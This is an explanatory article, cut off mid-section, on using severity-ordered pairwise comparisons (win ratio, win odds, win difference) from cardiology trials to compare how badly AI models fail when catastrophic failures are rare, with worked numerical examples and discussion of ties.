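# Severity-ordered pairwise comparison of AI models when catastrophic failures are rare

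## Why compare models by the severity of their failures

Severity-ordered pairwise comparison is a statistical method for judging which of two AI models fails less badly. An evaluator grades both models' outcomes on an ordered scale of harm, compares them in pairs, one from each model, and records a win for the model whose outcome did less harm. After many pairs, the evaluator summarizes the wins, losses and ties in a single figure such as the win ratio (wins divided by losses). Medical statisticians developed the method for clinical trials, where a death matters more than a hospital admission. Safety evaluators have a similar problem. Most of the failures they record are mild and the ones they worry about most are very rare, yet the usual summary figures either give both the same weight or depend on weights that people dispute.

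### Harm rates and weighted averages

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 responses from each of two models and assigns each response one of four severity levels, ordered by harm: none, minor (such as a rude reply), serious (such as medical advice that puts someone in hospital) and catastrophic (such as working help with an attack that kills many people).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 970 |
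| Minor | 38 | 22 |
| Serious | 2 | 6 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 2 |
| Harm rate | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Catastrophic-failure rate | 0% | 0.2% |
| Weighted mean harm, weights 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Weighted mean harm, weights 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.058 | 0.282 |

The harm rate is the share of a model's outcomes that are harmful at any severity level. By this measure Model B is safer, although it produced both catastrophic failures. Model A is safer by the catastrophic-failure rate, which is the share of outcomes at the top severity level. But that rate ignores all less severe harm, and here it is based on two failures in 2,000 responses. If the models were equally prone to catastrophic failure, there would be a one-in-four chance that both failures came from Model B.

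Real models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded the factual errors of 21 open-weight language models on a nine-grade scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 0.586. But on the curves Wang fitted to the more severe errors, each further point of severity cut the number of errors to about 22% of its previous value for DeepSeek and to under 8% for Ministral, so DeepSeek's errors extended much further toward the severe end of the scale. Wang reports that 85 of the 210 possible model pairs have similar error rates and clearly different severity curves. That count seems shaky, because it relies on human ratings of 519 answers from only 15 of the models, which make 105 pairs. Scoring by automated judges gave 31 pairs, which looks like the safer number.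 When Wang merged the nine grades into five, the ranking of the models by severity barely resembled the original one (a rank correlation of 0.16), which is a problem for anyone planning to use a short scale. Factual errors are also only a rough stand-in for harms.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that use software tools. One defence reduced the share of successful attacks to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached L4 on a graded scale that starts at L0.

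A weighted mean harm, which gives each severity level a number and averages over all outcomes, is the obvious fix, but the result can depend on the choice of weights. The last two rows of the table score the same responses with different weights. Model B comes out slightly ahead with evenly spaced weights, but almost five times worse when the weights rise tenfold at each harmful level.

Published scores also have to choose how much each severity level counts. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) assigns weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 to low, medium and high severity. Three low-severity disclosures therefore count as much as one high-severity disclosure, before the score is adjusted for disclaimers and agreement between judges. A bank might accept that ratio, but probably no one would accept it between rude replies and mass-casualty attacks,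 and it is hard to say what the right ratio would be.

Clinical researchers faced this disagreement earlier. In their review *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) write that difficulty agreeing on weights and the more complex analysis held back weighted measures of treatment effect. A ranking may be easier to agree on. In *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, Reed and Gouda (2025) describe a survey in which 1,028 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, judged the importance of nine clinical events. The rank order was consistent across age, sex and race, although the size of the weights varied by sex and race.

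This is probably the best empirical argument for using an order without weights, but it has limits. Reed and Gouda also report that patients and physicians differ over which events matter more, and that the order below death is often subjective. Using the wrong order can reverse a result. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) simulated a trial with 250 patients in each group and kept death at the top of the order throughout. The win ratio was between 1.18 and 1.31, in favour of the treatment, when hospital admission came second. It fell to 0.83 when quality of life came second and even small differences in it could decide a pair. The share of pairs decided by admissions fell from 32% to 4% after the swap.

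A single severity scale from none to catastrophic avoids that problem, since nobody disputes that a serious failure is worse than a minor one. People can still disagree about the grading, because someone has to decide whether a leaked medical record belongs on the same level as a wrong dose.

### The pairwise rule

Pairwise comparison keeps the order of the severity levels and drops the weights. The evaluator first fixes the unit of comparison, which is whatever goes into a pair: a single response, a whole session with a user, or a batch of many responses. Then, for one unit from each model:

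1. Compare the two units at the worst severity level. The one with fewer catastrophic outcomes wins the pair for its model.
2. If they are equal there, compare serious outcomes, and if those are equal too, minor ones. Stop at the first level that separates the units.
3. If no level separates them, call the pair a tie.

Wins and losses refer to the first-named model. In a comparison of A with B, a win means A's unit was less severe than B's.

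When each unit is one response with one grade, the response with the lower grade wins. Four possible grades on each side make sixteen combinations, of which six are wins, six are losses and four are ties. The procedure doesn't really descend through the levels, because each response is at only one of them.

The descent through severity levels starts to matter when a unit holds several outcomes. In another invented example, each model has a session of 20 responses with no catastrophic outcomes. Model A's session contains one serious outcome and five minor ones, while Model B's contains two serious outcomes and no minor ones. The models tie at the catastrophic level, so the comparison moves to the serious level, where A wins because it has fewer failures. Minor failures are not compared, so A would still win if it had fifteen of them.

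No number of lower-ranked events can outweigh one higher-ranked event, which Reed and Gouda count among the method's shortcomings. In a heart trial, a patient who has one heart attack loses to a patient who has repeated procedures to reopen blocked arteries. Whether this is a flaw depends on how severe the top level is. If a failure could kill thousands of people, most evaluators would presumably want no number of rude replies to offset it. The strictness is harder to defend at the boundary between minor and serious failures.

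The severity order determines which model wins a pair, but not how much the win counts. If A's response is harmless, A gets one win whether B's is catastrophic or merely rude. With single graded responses, the tally therefore gives catastrophes no extra weight, which matters to an evaluator who adopts the method to make them count for more.

The closest medical parallel to grading single responses is the SOS-AMI trial, which Pocock and colleagues describe in their 2024 review. It tests selatogrel, a drug that patients inject themselves when they suspect another heart attack. The planned outcome is a six-level scale from death within seven days to no event, and in every pair of patients the one with the less severe outcome wins. A common odds ratio would instead give a single figure for how far treatment shifts the odds of a worse outcome, but it assumes that the drug helps equally at every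 cut-off on the scale. Regulators encouraged the win ratio for that reason.

### The clinical origin

Cardiology trials often use a composite endpoint, which pools several kinds of event, such as death and admission for heart failure, into one measure. The standard analysis uses the time to each patient's first event, whichever kind it is. Reed and Gouda point out that a patient who enters hospital at three months therefore counts as worse off than one who dies at any later date.

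The losses can be large. EMPEROR-Preserved compared the drug empagliflozin with placebo in 5,988 patients with heart failure. According to Pocock and colleagues, its primary analysis left out 148 cardiovascular deaths, about a third of the total, because those patients had been admitted to hospital before they died. It also left out 337 repeat admissions. In another trial, CLEAR, bempedoic acid did well on a four-part composite. The gains came mostly from fewer heart attacks and artery-opening procedures, the least important parts, while there were slightly more cardiovascular deaths on the drug. Model B in the table above has a similar profile, with fewer bad outcomes in total but slightly more of the worst ones.

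Three papers developed the pairwise approach, each to address a somewhat different problem. Finkelstein and Schoenfeld (1999), in *Combining mortality and longitudinal measures in clinical trials*, started from trials that judged a treatment by one event, such as death, although the investigators had also tracked other measures of patients' health over time. Their test combines the time to an event with one of those repeated measures, so that a substantial difference on either can count as evidence of an effect. They applied it to AIDS and paediatric trials. The test produces a P-value for whether the groups differ, but does not estimate the size of the difference.

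In *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem* (2010), Marc Buyse provided a way to measure how large the difference between two groups is. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. Buyse extended it to any number of outcomes of any type, provided that the analyst ranks them by priority. His measure is the share of pairs the treatment wins minus the share it loses. He called it the proportion in favour of treatment, and later authors call it the net benefit or the win difference.

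Two years later, Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012) introduced the win ratio in *The win ratio* to address the first-event problem. They matched each treated patient with a control patient of similar risk and asked which of the two had a cardiovascular death first. If that was unknown, they asked who was first hospitalized with heart failure, and if that did not decide it either, the pair was a tie. Where matching was impractical, they compared every treated patient with every control. They tried the method on data from three existing heart trials, and it has since become widely used in cardiology.

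### What AI safety evaluations report instead

Most AI safety benchmarks, the standard test sets used to score models, mainly measure the harm rate or something like it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or wholly on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify their levels by prior research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 take their levels from their creators' judgement or from a language model, or give no rationale.

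Research on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, looks much the same. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 papers and found that 86.8% report the share of attacks that succeed, while 27.6% report some kind of harm score. Nearly a third do not define what counts as harmful. This matters for severity grading too, because a team that has not defined harm can hardly rank harms by severity.

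Some studies already grade failures by severity. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians labelled potentially harmful medical recommendations on a World Health Organization scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts responses into negligible, low, moderate and high harm, although those grades combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of medical cases, depending on the model. Data like these could be used directly in a pairwise comparison, but so far these papers have summarised them with rates, distributions and severity-weighted scores.

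As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied a severity-ordered win ratio to AI safety. Perhaps the closest is *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which compares pairs of models by the odds that one produces more severe harm than the other. This is the kind of odds ratio that SOS-AMI's designers chose not to use. AI evaluations already use wins and ties. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports win differences, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks language models from wins and ties. In both, however, a win means that an expert or a judge model preferred one answer to another.

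Most of the evidence on how severity-ordered pairwise comparison behaves is clinical, and much of it comes from trials in which the worst outcome was common. In PARTNER, the first cardiology trial to use the Finkelstein-Schoenfeld test, about half of the control patients died. Catastrophic failures of AI models are hopefully several orders of magnitude rarer.

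## The win ratio, the win odds and the win difference

Comparing outcomes in pairs gives an evaluator three proportions that add up to 1: the shares of pairs that the first-named model won (W), lost (L) and tied (T). Each summary measure combines them differently.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Value when wins equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | W / L | 0 to infinity | 1 |
| Win odds | (W + T/2) / (L + T/2) | 0 to infinity | 1 |
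| Win difference | W − L | −1 to 1 | 0 |

*Statistical inference with win statistics in cluster-randomized trials with hierarchical composite outcomes* (Fang, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines the measures for whole populations. In a clinical trial, W is the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen control patient. For AI models, it is the chance that a randomly chosen outcome of one model is less severe than a randomly chosen outcome of the other. The counts from an evaluation only estimate these chances, so another sample of responses would give slightly different figures.

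The win ratio has no finite value if the model never loses a pair, which can easily happen in a small evaluation. Brunner (2020), in *The Success-Odds*, gives an example with three possible results. Both treatments produce the middle result 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the weaker treatment produces the worst result and the better one produces the best. The better treatment never loses, so its win ratio is infinite, even though 81% of pairs are ties. Its win odds, which Brunner calls the success odds, are 1.47.

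### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An evaluator grades 1,000 responses from each of two models. Model A produces 2 catastrophic failures, 50 minor failures and 948 harmless responses. Model B produces no catastrophic failures, 80 minor failures and 920 harmless responses. Neither model has any serious failures. Comparing every response from A with every response from B makes a million pairs:

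| | B harmless (920) | B minor (80) |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless (948) | 872,160 ties | 75,840 wins |
| A minor (50) | 46,000 losses | 4,000 ties |
| A catastrophic (2) | 1,840 losses | 160 losses |

Model A wins 75,840 pairs (7.584%), loses 48,000 (4.8%) and ties 876,160 (87.616%). That gives:

- Win ratio: 7.584 / 4.8 = 1.58
- Win odds: (7.584 + 43.808) / (4.8 + 43.808) = 1.06
- Win difference: 7.584 − 4.8 = 2.784, or about 2.8 percentage points

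Model A does better than model B on all three measures, although it is the only model with catastrophic failures. Weighting the harms steeply (0, 1, 10 and 100) would reverse the result, giving a weighted mean harm of 0.25 for A and 0.08 for B.

### Wins and losses by severity level

To see where A's lead comes from, the evaluator can sort the untied pairs by the severity level that decided them.

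| Severity level | Pairs that reach it | A wins | A loses | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 100% | 0% | 0.2% | −0.2 points |
| Serious | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Minor | 99.8% | 7.584% | 4.6% | +2.984 points |
| Total | | 7.584% | 4.8% | +2.784 points |

Each of A's two catastrophic failures loses to all 1,000 of B's responses, which lowers A's win difference by 0.2 percentage points. The other pairs are tied until the minor level, where A gains almost 3 points because it has 30 fewer minor failures than B.

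*Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (McCoy, Leopold and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this breakdown. Each level contributes the share of pairs that reach it, meaning pairs that tied at every level above, multiplied by the win difference among those pairs. These contributions add up to the overall win difference. In the example, the minor level contributes 99.8% of 2.99 points. McCoy and colleagues warn that when events at the upper levels are rare, nearly every pair reaches the lowest level, which can dominate the total despite ranking last.

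Something similar happened in TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device that repairs a leaking heart valve. According to Pocock and colleagues, the win difference was +0.8 points for death or valve surgery, −3.0 points for hospital admissions and +14.4 points for patients' own ratings of their health. The apparent success, an overall win ratio of 1.48, came from the lowest level, the patients' ratings. These ratings are less reliable because patients knew whether they had received the device.

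The win difference suits this kind of breakdown because the win differences at each level add up to the overall win difference. Win ratios don't add up this way; for example, Model A's is 0 at the catastrophic level, 1.65 at the minor level and 1.58 overall. Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting the win difference next to the win ratio, partly because the win difference shows how much each level contributes.

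### Converting one measure into another

Anyone who knows the win difference (D, as a fraction) can calculate the win odds. To get the win ratio, they also need the share of ties:

- Win odds = (1 + D) / (1 − D)
- Win ratio = (1 − T + D) / (1 − T − D)

Both formulas follow from W − L = D and W + L = 1 − T. Adding and subtracting these equations gives W = (1 − T + D)/2 and L = (1 − T − D)/2, and dividing W by L gives the win ratio. Adding T/2 to both W and L gives (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2, and dividing the first by the second gives the win odds. In the example, D is 0.02784 and T is 0.87616, so the win odds are 1.02784 / 0.97216 = 1.06 and the win ratio is 0.15168 / 0.096 = 1.58.

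The formulas also help check published figures. For the heart-failure trial EMPEROR-Preserved, Pocock and colleagues report a win ratio of 1.25, ties in 75.6% of pairs and a win difference of 1.9 points. But a win ratio of 1.25 among the remaining 24.4% of pairs implies a win difference of about 2.7 points. At least one of the three figures seems to be wrong, or to come from a different calculation. Their figures for another trial, PARTNER, are consistent.

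All three measures give the same winner. The win ratio is above 1 exactly when W is larger than L. The same is true of the win odds, because adding half the ties to both W and L cannot change which is larger. The win difference is above 0 in the same cases. If W equals L, the win ratio and win odds are both 1 and the win difference is 0.

Significance tests should usually agree as well. *An IPCW Adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials Incorporating Equivalence Margins* (2025) shows that tests of the three measures are equivalent in large samples because they all use the contrast between the win and loss probabilities. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* (Rylance, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed five Swedish-led heart trials. Across eight comparisons, the P-values for the win ratio and the win odds differed by at most 0.10 and never fell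 on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

But an advantage can look large on one measure and small on another. IAMI, one of the five trials, gave heart-attack patients either a flu vaccine or a placebo. The vaccine's win ratio was 1.40, but 88% of pairs were ties, so the win difference works out at only 2 points and the win odds were 1.04. EMPULSE, a trial of empagliflozin in acute heart failure, had almost the same win ratio, 1.38, but only about 6% of its pairs were ties, and its win difference was 14.9 points. Ranking the two treatments by win ratio would make them look about equally good.

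When some pairs are tied, the win ratio is further from 1 than the win odds, unless wins and losses are equal. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault of the win ratio, but the gap can be large. In the example, the same million pairs give a win ratio of 1.58 and win odds of 1.06.

### The link to the Mann-Whitney test

The numerator of the win odds, W + T/2, is much older than the win ratio. It is the probability that a random outcome of one model is less severe than a random outcome of the other, with ties counted as half. Statisticians call it the Mann-Whitney effect, after the 1947 test on which Buyse built his method. Brunner notes that the original test assumed no ties and that Putter extended it in 1955 to allow them.

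Model A's Mann-Whitney effect is 51.4%, which is its chance of winning if someone draws one response from each model at random and settles ties with a coin toss. The win odds are this chance divided by its complement, 51.4 / 48.6, and the win difference is twice the chance minus 1.

When the unit of comparison is a single graded response, severity-ordered comparison over all pairs amounts to a Mann-Whitney analysis of the grades. *Composite endpoints, including patient reported outcomes, in rare diseases* makes the same point about pairwise comparison of any single outcome. Evaluators can therefore use a familiar test and standard software, but the method adds little for single responses beyond a choice of summary statistic.

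Wang and Pocock (2013), in *A win ratio approach to comparing ordinal or non-normal outcomes*, proposed the win ratio for ordered grades because the Mann-Whitney test gives a P-value without estimating the size of the effect. Brunner objects that a doctor can learn little about the benefit to a patient from a Mann-Whitney effect of, for example, 0.667. The equivalent win odds are 2, which is probably easier to grasp.

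AI researchers often report a "win rate", a term that can mean two things. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which compares forecasting systems question by question, a tie counts as half a win. A win rate of 50% therefore means that wins and losses are equal, as with the Mann-Whitney effect. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* counts only outright wins. The physicians in that study preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%. Gemini was slightly ahead despite a win rate far below 50%, because 50% is not the break-even point under this definition. With ties counted as half, its win rate would be about 51%.

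### Yes/no outcomes

The pairwise measures turn into familiar ones when an evaluator records only whether each response was harmful. Let *a* be Model A's harm rate and *b* Model B's. Over all pairs, A wins when its response is harmless and B's is harmful, which happens in a share (1 − *a*) × *b* of pairs. It loses in a share *a* × (1 − *b*). Therefore:

- Win ratio = *b*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *b*))
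- Win difference = *b*(1 − *a*) − *a*(1 − *b*) = *b* − *a*

With yes/no grades, the win ratio is the ordinary odds ratio, as Brunner shows. It is the odds that B's response is harmful, *b*/(1 − *b*), divided by the same odds for A. The win difference is the difference between the two harm rates. An evaluator could therefore calculate both without forming any pairs.

In the example, A's harm rate is 5.2% and B's is 8%. If the evaluator treats every harmful response alike, the win ratio is 1.585 and the win difference is 2.8 points. Using the severity grades barely changes these values, to 1.580 and 2.784 points.

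Brunner uses yes/no outcomes to argue against the win ratio. He compares treatments with success rates of 82.1% and 60%, then treatments with success rates of 99% and 97%. The win ratio is 3.06 both times, while the win odds fall from 1.57 to 1.04. He finds the win odds more intuitive because 96% of pairs in the second comparison are ties and he sees hardly any difference between the treatments. This argument seems less convincing for safety evaluation, where a model that fails 1% of the time instead of 3% could prevent a great deal of harm. For yes/no outcomes, the win ratio equals the odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the failure rates when failures are rare (3.06 against 3 in this case), so the win ratio gives useful information here.

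The identity with the odds ratio depends on comparing all pairs, which *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) describes as the usual choice. The paper also shows that other ways of pairing can change the win ratio, sometimes enough to reverse a trial's treatment recommendation.

### How to read the numbers

A win ratio of 1.58 means that Model A won 158 pairs for every 100 it lost. Among untied pairs, its chance of winning is 1.58 / 2.58, or 61%. Only 12.4% of the pairs in the example have a winner, so the restriction to untied pairs matters, but people who use the method sometimes leave it out. For example, Rylance and colleagues write that a win ratio of 1.5 gives a patient a 0.6 probability of success on the treatment, although vaccinated patients in their IAMI data won only about 7% of all pairs and lost about 5%.

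Model A's harm rate is 35% lower than B's, its rate of minor failures is 37.5% lower, and its catastrophic-failure rate is higher, so a win ratio of 1.58 does not mean that A does 58% less harm. In clinical trials, the equivalent mistake is to read the win ratio as a reduction in risk. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) gives the example of ATTR-ACT, a trial of the heart drug tafamidis, in which the win ratio was 1.70 but a conventional analysis suggested that the drug reduced risk by 20% to 30%.

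Every win counts the same, so a large win ratio can also come from a trivial benefit. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (Kronthaler, Schwenkglenks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that delays death by an average of one week.

Win odds of 1.06 mean that A would win 106 pairs for every 100 it lost if coin tosses settled the ties. The odds that a response is safe are a different quantity, about 18 to 1 for Model A and 11.5 to 1 for Model B, though the two are easy to confuse. Because 88% of pairs are tied, even a model that won every untied pair would have win odds of only about 1.3, so a value close to 1 doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Pocock and colleagues feel that the win odds don't provide insight and do not recommend them.

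The win difference of 2.8 points is probably the easiest of the three to explain. In every 1,000 pairs, A wins about 28 more than it loses. But this only counts pairs, and can't show whether A's advantage is worth having. Someone who switched from B to A would see 30 fewer minor failures and 2 more catastrophic ones in every 1,000 responses. Each catastrophic failure lowers A's win difference by 0.1 points, about as much as avoiding a minor failure raises it.

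## What to do with tied pairs

In the worked example, 88% of the million pairs are ties. The win ratio leaves them out, while the win odds split them evenly between the two models. Statisticians disagree about which approach is right, and the answer depends partly on why a pair tied.

### Where ties come from

In a harmless tie, neither response did harm. In a same-level tie, both did harm and received the same grade, often because the scale is coarse. "Serious" might cover both a night in hospital and a permanent injury, which a finer scale would separate. An unresolved pair is missing a grade, perhaps because a session crashed or an automated judge refused to grade a response. Analysts often record such a pair as a tie, although nobody knows whether the outcomes were equal.

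In clinical trials, unresolved pairs mostly come from patients who drop out. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Win statistics (win ratio, win odds, and net benefit)*, describe two patients who both die, one earlier than the other. The patient who lived longer should win, but if the other left the trial before dying, the investigators never learn of that death and record a tie. Dong and colleagues worry less about pairs that tie because the trial ended, since those patients were generally doing about equally well at that point. Tests of AI models also have cut-offs. If an evaluator stops every session after 20 turns, two harmless sessions tie, even if one of the models would have caused harm on turn 30.

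When failures are rare, almost all ties are harmless ones. A same-level tie needs two harmful responses to meet in one pair, which becomes very unlikely as harm rates fall. If the models' harm rates are *a* and *b*, harmless ties make up (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of all pairs and same-level ties at most *a* × *b*. For two models with equal harm rates:

| Harm rate of each model | Harmless ties | Same-level ties, at most | One harmless, one harmful |
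|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.0001% | 0.2% |

In the worked example, 99.5% of the ties pair two harmless outcomes, and the rest pair two minor failures. The designers of SOS-AMI, the heart-attack trial with a six-level scale, also expect many ties, because most patients will have no event.

Harmless ties need no statistical correction. *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) notes that when every outcome is known, comparing all pairs gives unbiased estimates of the chances of a win, a loss and a tie. The dispute about harmless ties is therefore over how to describe an agreed result, whereas unresolved pairs can make the result itself wrong.

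### The case for counting ties

Ajufo and colleagues list ignoring ties as a fallacy because they think it makes treatments look much better than they are. They give the win odds for three heart trials to show the difference. The table below shows these alongside two trials from the review by Pocock and colleagues, with missing figures calculated from the published ones.

| Trial | Ties | Win ratio | Win odds | Win difference |
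|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | 11.7% | 1.87 | 1.73 | 26.8 points |
| PARAGLIDE-HF | 26.6% | 1.19 | 1.14 | 6.6 points |
| TRILUMINATE | 38.0% | 1.48 | 1.28 | 12.1 points |
| PARADISE-MI | 70.7% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 2.3 points |
| EMPEROR-Preserved | 75.6% | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.9 points |

Ajufo and colleagues say that trials with many patients tend to have more ties. That is probably true, but only because researchers need large trials when events are rare. Doubling the number of patients in a trial doesn't change the expected share of ties. Likewise, collecting more responses in an AI evaluation produces more decided pairs without changing their expected share of the total.

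Their claim that the win ratio overestimates the effect also seems too strong. The win ratio of 1.48 in TRILUMINATE accurately describes the decided pairs, and it overstates the effect only if a reader applies it to all pairs.

Their advice is better supported for non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is about as good as an existing one. They recommend the win odds there because ties are evidence of similarity. A developer who wants to show that an updated model is no less safe than its predecessor is in the same position. Suppose the two versions tie in 9,990 of 10,000 pairs, and the update wins three of the other ten and loses seven. Its win ratio is 0.43, which looks alarming, but its win difference is only −0.04 percentage points.

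Brunner objects that the win ratio can grow when measurement gets worse. He compares two groups of five invented measurements, first recorded to one decimal place and then rounded more and more coarsely. The averages stay at 4 and 3, and the win odds stay at 2.125. But the share of ties rises from zero to 64%, and the win ratio rises from 2.125 to 2.5, then 2.8, and finally infinity. The last value is infinite because the coarsest rounding turns every loss into a tie.

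The same thing can happen with ordered grades. Brunner gives an example with a six-grade scale, where 13% of pairs tie, the win ratio is 5.69 and the win odds are 4.13. Merging the third, fourth and fifth grades raises the share of ties to 31% and the win ratio to 16.25, while the win odds stay at 4.13. The merger turns 9% of pairs from wins into ties and another 9% from losses into ties, so the gap between wins and losses stays the same but their ratio goes from 74:13 to 65:4. Brunner warns that an analyst could exploit this by choosing a coarser scale to get a higher win ratio.

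The win odds held steady because the wins and losses that became ties happened to cancel out. If Brunner had merged the two lowest grades, only wins would have become ties, and the win odds would have fallen from 4.13 to 3.76.

When failures are rare, merging harmful grades hardly matters on either measure, because it only affects the very few pairs in which both responses were harmful. This is why yes/no grades gave almost the same win ratio in the worked example. The line between harmless and minor matters much more. If the evaluator counts minor failures as harmless, Model A wins no pairs, loses 2,000 because of its two catastrophic failures and ties the rest, and all three measures favour Model B.

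Brunner's remaining objections concern yes/no outcomes and results without losses. Besides the two yes/no comparisons that shared a win ratio of 3.06, he considers a treatment compared with one that works half the time. Raising the first treatment's success rate from 90% to 95% more than doubles the win ratio, from 9 to 19, but the win odds only rise from 2.3 to 2.6. Brunner thinks the win odds reflect the improvement more faithfully, because it would hardly be visible on a graph. The earlier reply applies here too, since the failure rate has halved.

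The objection about results without losses is harder to dismiss. If Model A has no failures in 1,000 responses and Model B has three, A never loses a pair and its win ratio is infinite. But if the two models were equally safe and produced three failures between them, all three would come from B one time in eight. The win odds stay finite, at 1.006, but an evaluator learns very little from that figure either.

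### The reply from Pocock and colleagues

Pocock and colleagues give another reason to report the win difference beside the win ratio, which is that any relative measure needs an absolute one. In their view, reporting both also answers the complaint that the win ratio ignores ties.

PARTNER and EMPEROR-Preserved show why this helps. PARTNER tested a replacement heart valve in 358 patients who were unsuitable for surgery. Deaths and repeat admissions were so common that only 11.7% of pairs tied. The win ratio was 1.87 and the win difference was 26.8 points. In EMPEROR-Preserved, most patients survived without being admitted for heart failure. The win ratio was 1.25, but the win difference was only 2 or 3 points. A reader who saw only the win ratios would miss most of the difference between these two results.

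Their objection that the win odds lack insight is only two sentences long and is more of an opinion than an argument. Other statisticians have not followed it. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) describes the win odds as generally preferred when ties are more than negligible. Scheidegger, Wandel and Mütze (2025), in *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds*, are still developing the measure for use in heart trials.

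The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the win odds can be calculated from the win difference. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* shows that, for small effects, the natural logarithm of the win odds is about twice the win difference. When failures are rare, the win odds are therefore roughly 1 plus twice the win difference. For example, a win difference of 2.8 percentage points gives win odds of about 1.056, close to the exact value of 1.057. Readers can thus get the win odds, which Brunner wants, from the pair of figures that Pocock and colleagues recommend.

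Giving half credit for ties changes the size of an effect but never its direction. *Interpreting the Win Ratio in Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "penalizing" trials with many ties. But half credit can change how results rank against each other. EMPEROR-Preserved has a higher win ratio than PARAGLIDE-HF (1.25 against 1.19) but lower win odds (1.04 against 1.14). Similarly, an evaluator who tests several new models against the same old one could find that one new model has the highest win ratio and another has the highest win odds.

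Half credit also narrows confidence intervals, which Dong and colleagues suggest may be an advantage of the win odds when ties are common. In CHARM, a trial of the drug candesartan in 7,599 heart-failure patients, the 95% interval at six months was 1.26 to 1.70 for the win ratio and 1.04 to 1.10 for the win odds. But the win odds estimate was also much closer to 1, and Dong and colleagues show that the evidence against "no difference" was about equally strong on both measures.

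They also note that the win ratio equals the win odds that would result if the tied pairs split in the same proportion as the decided ones. In the worked example, Model A would get 61% of the ties and Model B 39%. This may be a reasonable guess for pairs that tied because a trial ended early, but two harmless responses are equal, so there is no reason to credit A with 61% of those ties. Dong and colleagues say this is why the win odds may be preferable for ordered grades.

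Still, a good argument for the win ratio is that it can stay stable while the share of ties changes. Dong and colleagues simulated trials in which a treatment cut the rate of events by a constant 40%. The win ratio was close to its true value of 1.67 at every check between month 1 and month 18. The win odds rose from 1.08 to 1.63 over the same period, because patients had more events and the share of ties fell from 84% to 4%. Real trials can behave differently. In CHARM, the win ratio fell from 1.46 at six months to 1.19 at three years, while the win odds stayed between 1.07 and 1.10.

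In AI testing, the difficulty of the prompts has an effect similar to the length of a trial. Suppose that Model B causes harm twice as often as Model A, whatever the prompts (an invented example with yes/no grades):

| Prompts | A's harm rate | B's harm rate | Win ratio | Win odds | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 1% | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.5 points |
| Adversarial | 5% | 10% | 2.11 | 1.11 | 5 points |

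The win ratio stays close to 2, while the win odds depend mostly on how often the prompts provoke a failure. Someone could make two models look equally safe by adding thousands of prompts that neither would fail on, which would move the win odds towards 1. This is the reverse of the manipulation that Brunner worries about, and is probably easier to carry out.

The win difference shrinks in the same way, but readers can at least easily recognize it as an absolute figure that depends on the test. Reporting it beside the win ratio, as Pocock and colleagues recommend, seems the better choice for rare failures. Adding the win odds does no harm, but it gives the reader no new information.

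### Breaking ties with another outcome

Another option is to have fewer ties. Trial investigators often do this by adding a lower-priority outcome that decides pairs still tied on the important ones.

The EMPULSE trial used a symptom score to break ties. It followed 530 patients for 90 days after an episode of acute heart failure. It compared pairs of patients first on time to death, then on the number of heart-failure events, and then on time to the first such event. Most patients survived without an event, so 69.5% of pairs were still tied after these three levels. The fourth level compared changes in scores on a symptom questionnaire, which cut the share of ties to about 6%.

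Pocock and colleagues report that the symptom score supplied 8.8 of the 14.9 points of win difference. From this, it is possible to work out the results without the score:

| | Ties | Win ratio | Win odds | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death and heart-failure events | 69.5% | 1.50 | 1.13 | 6.1 points |
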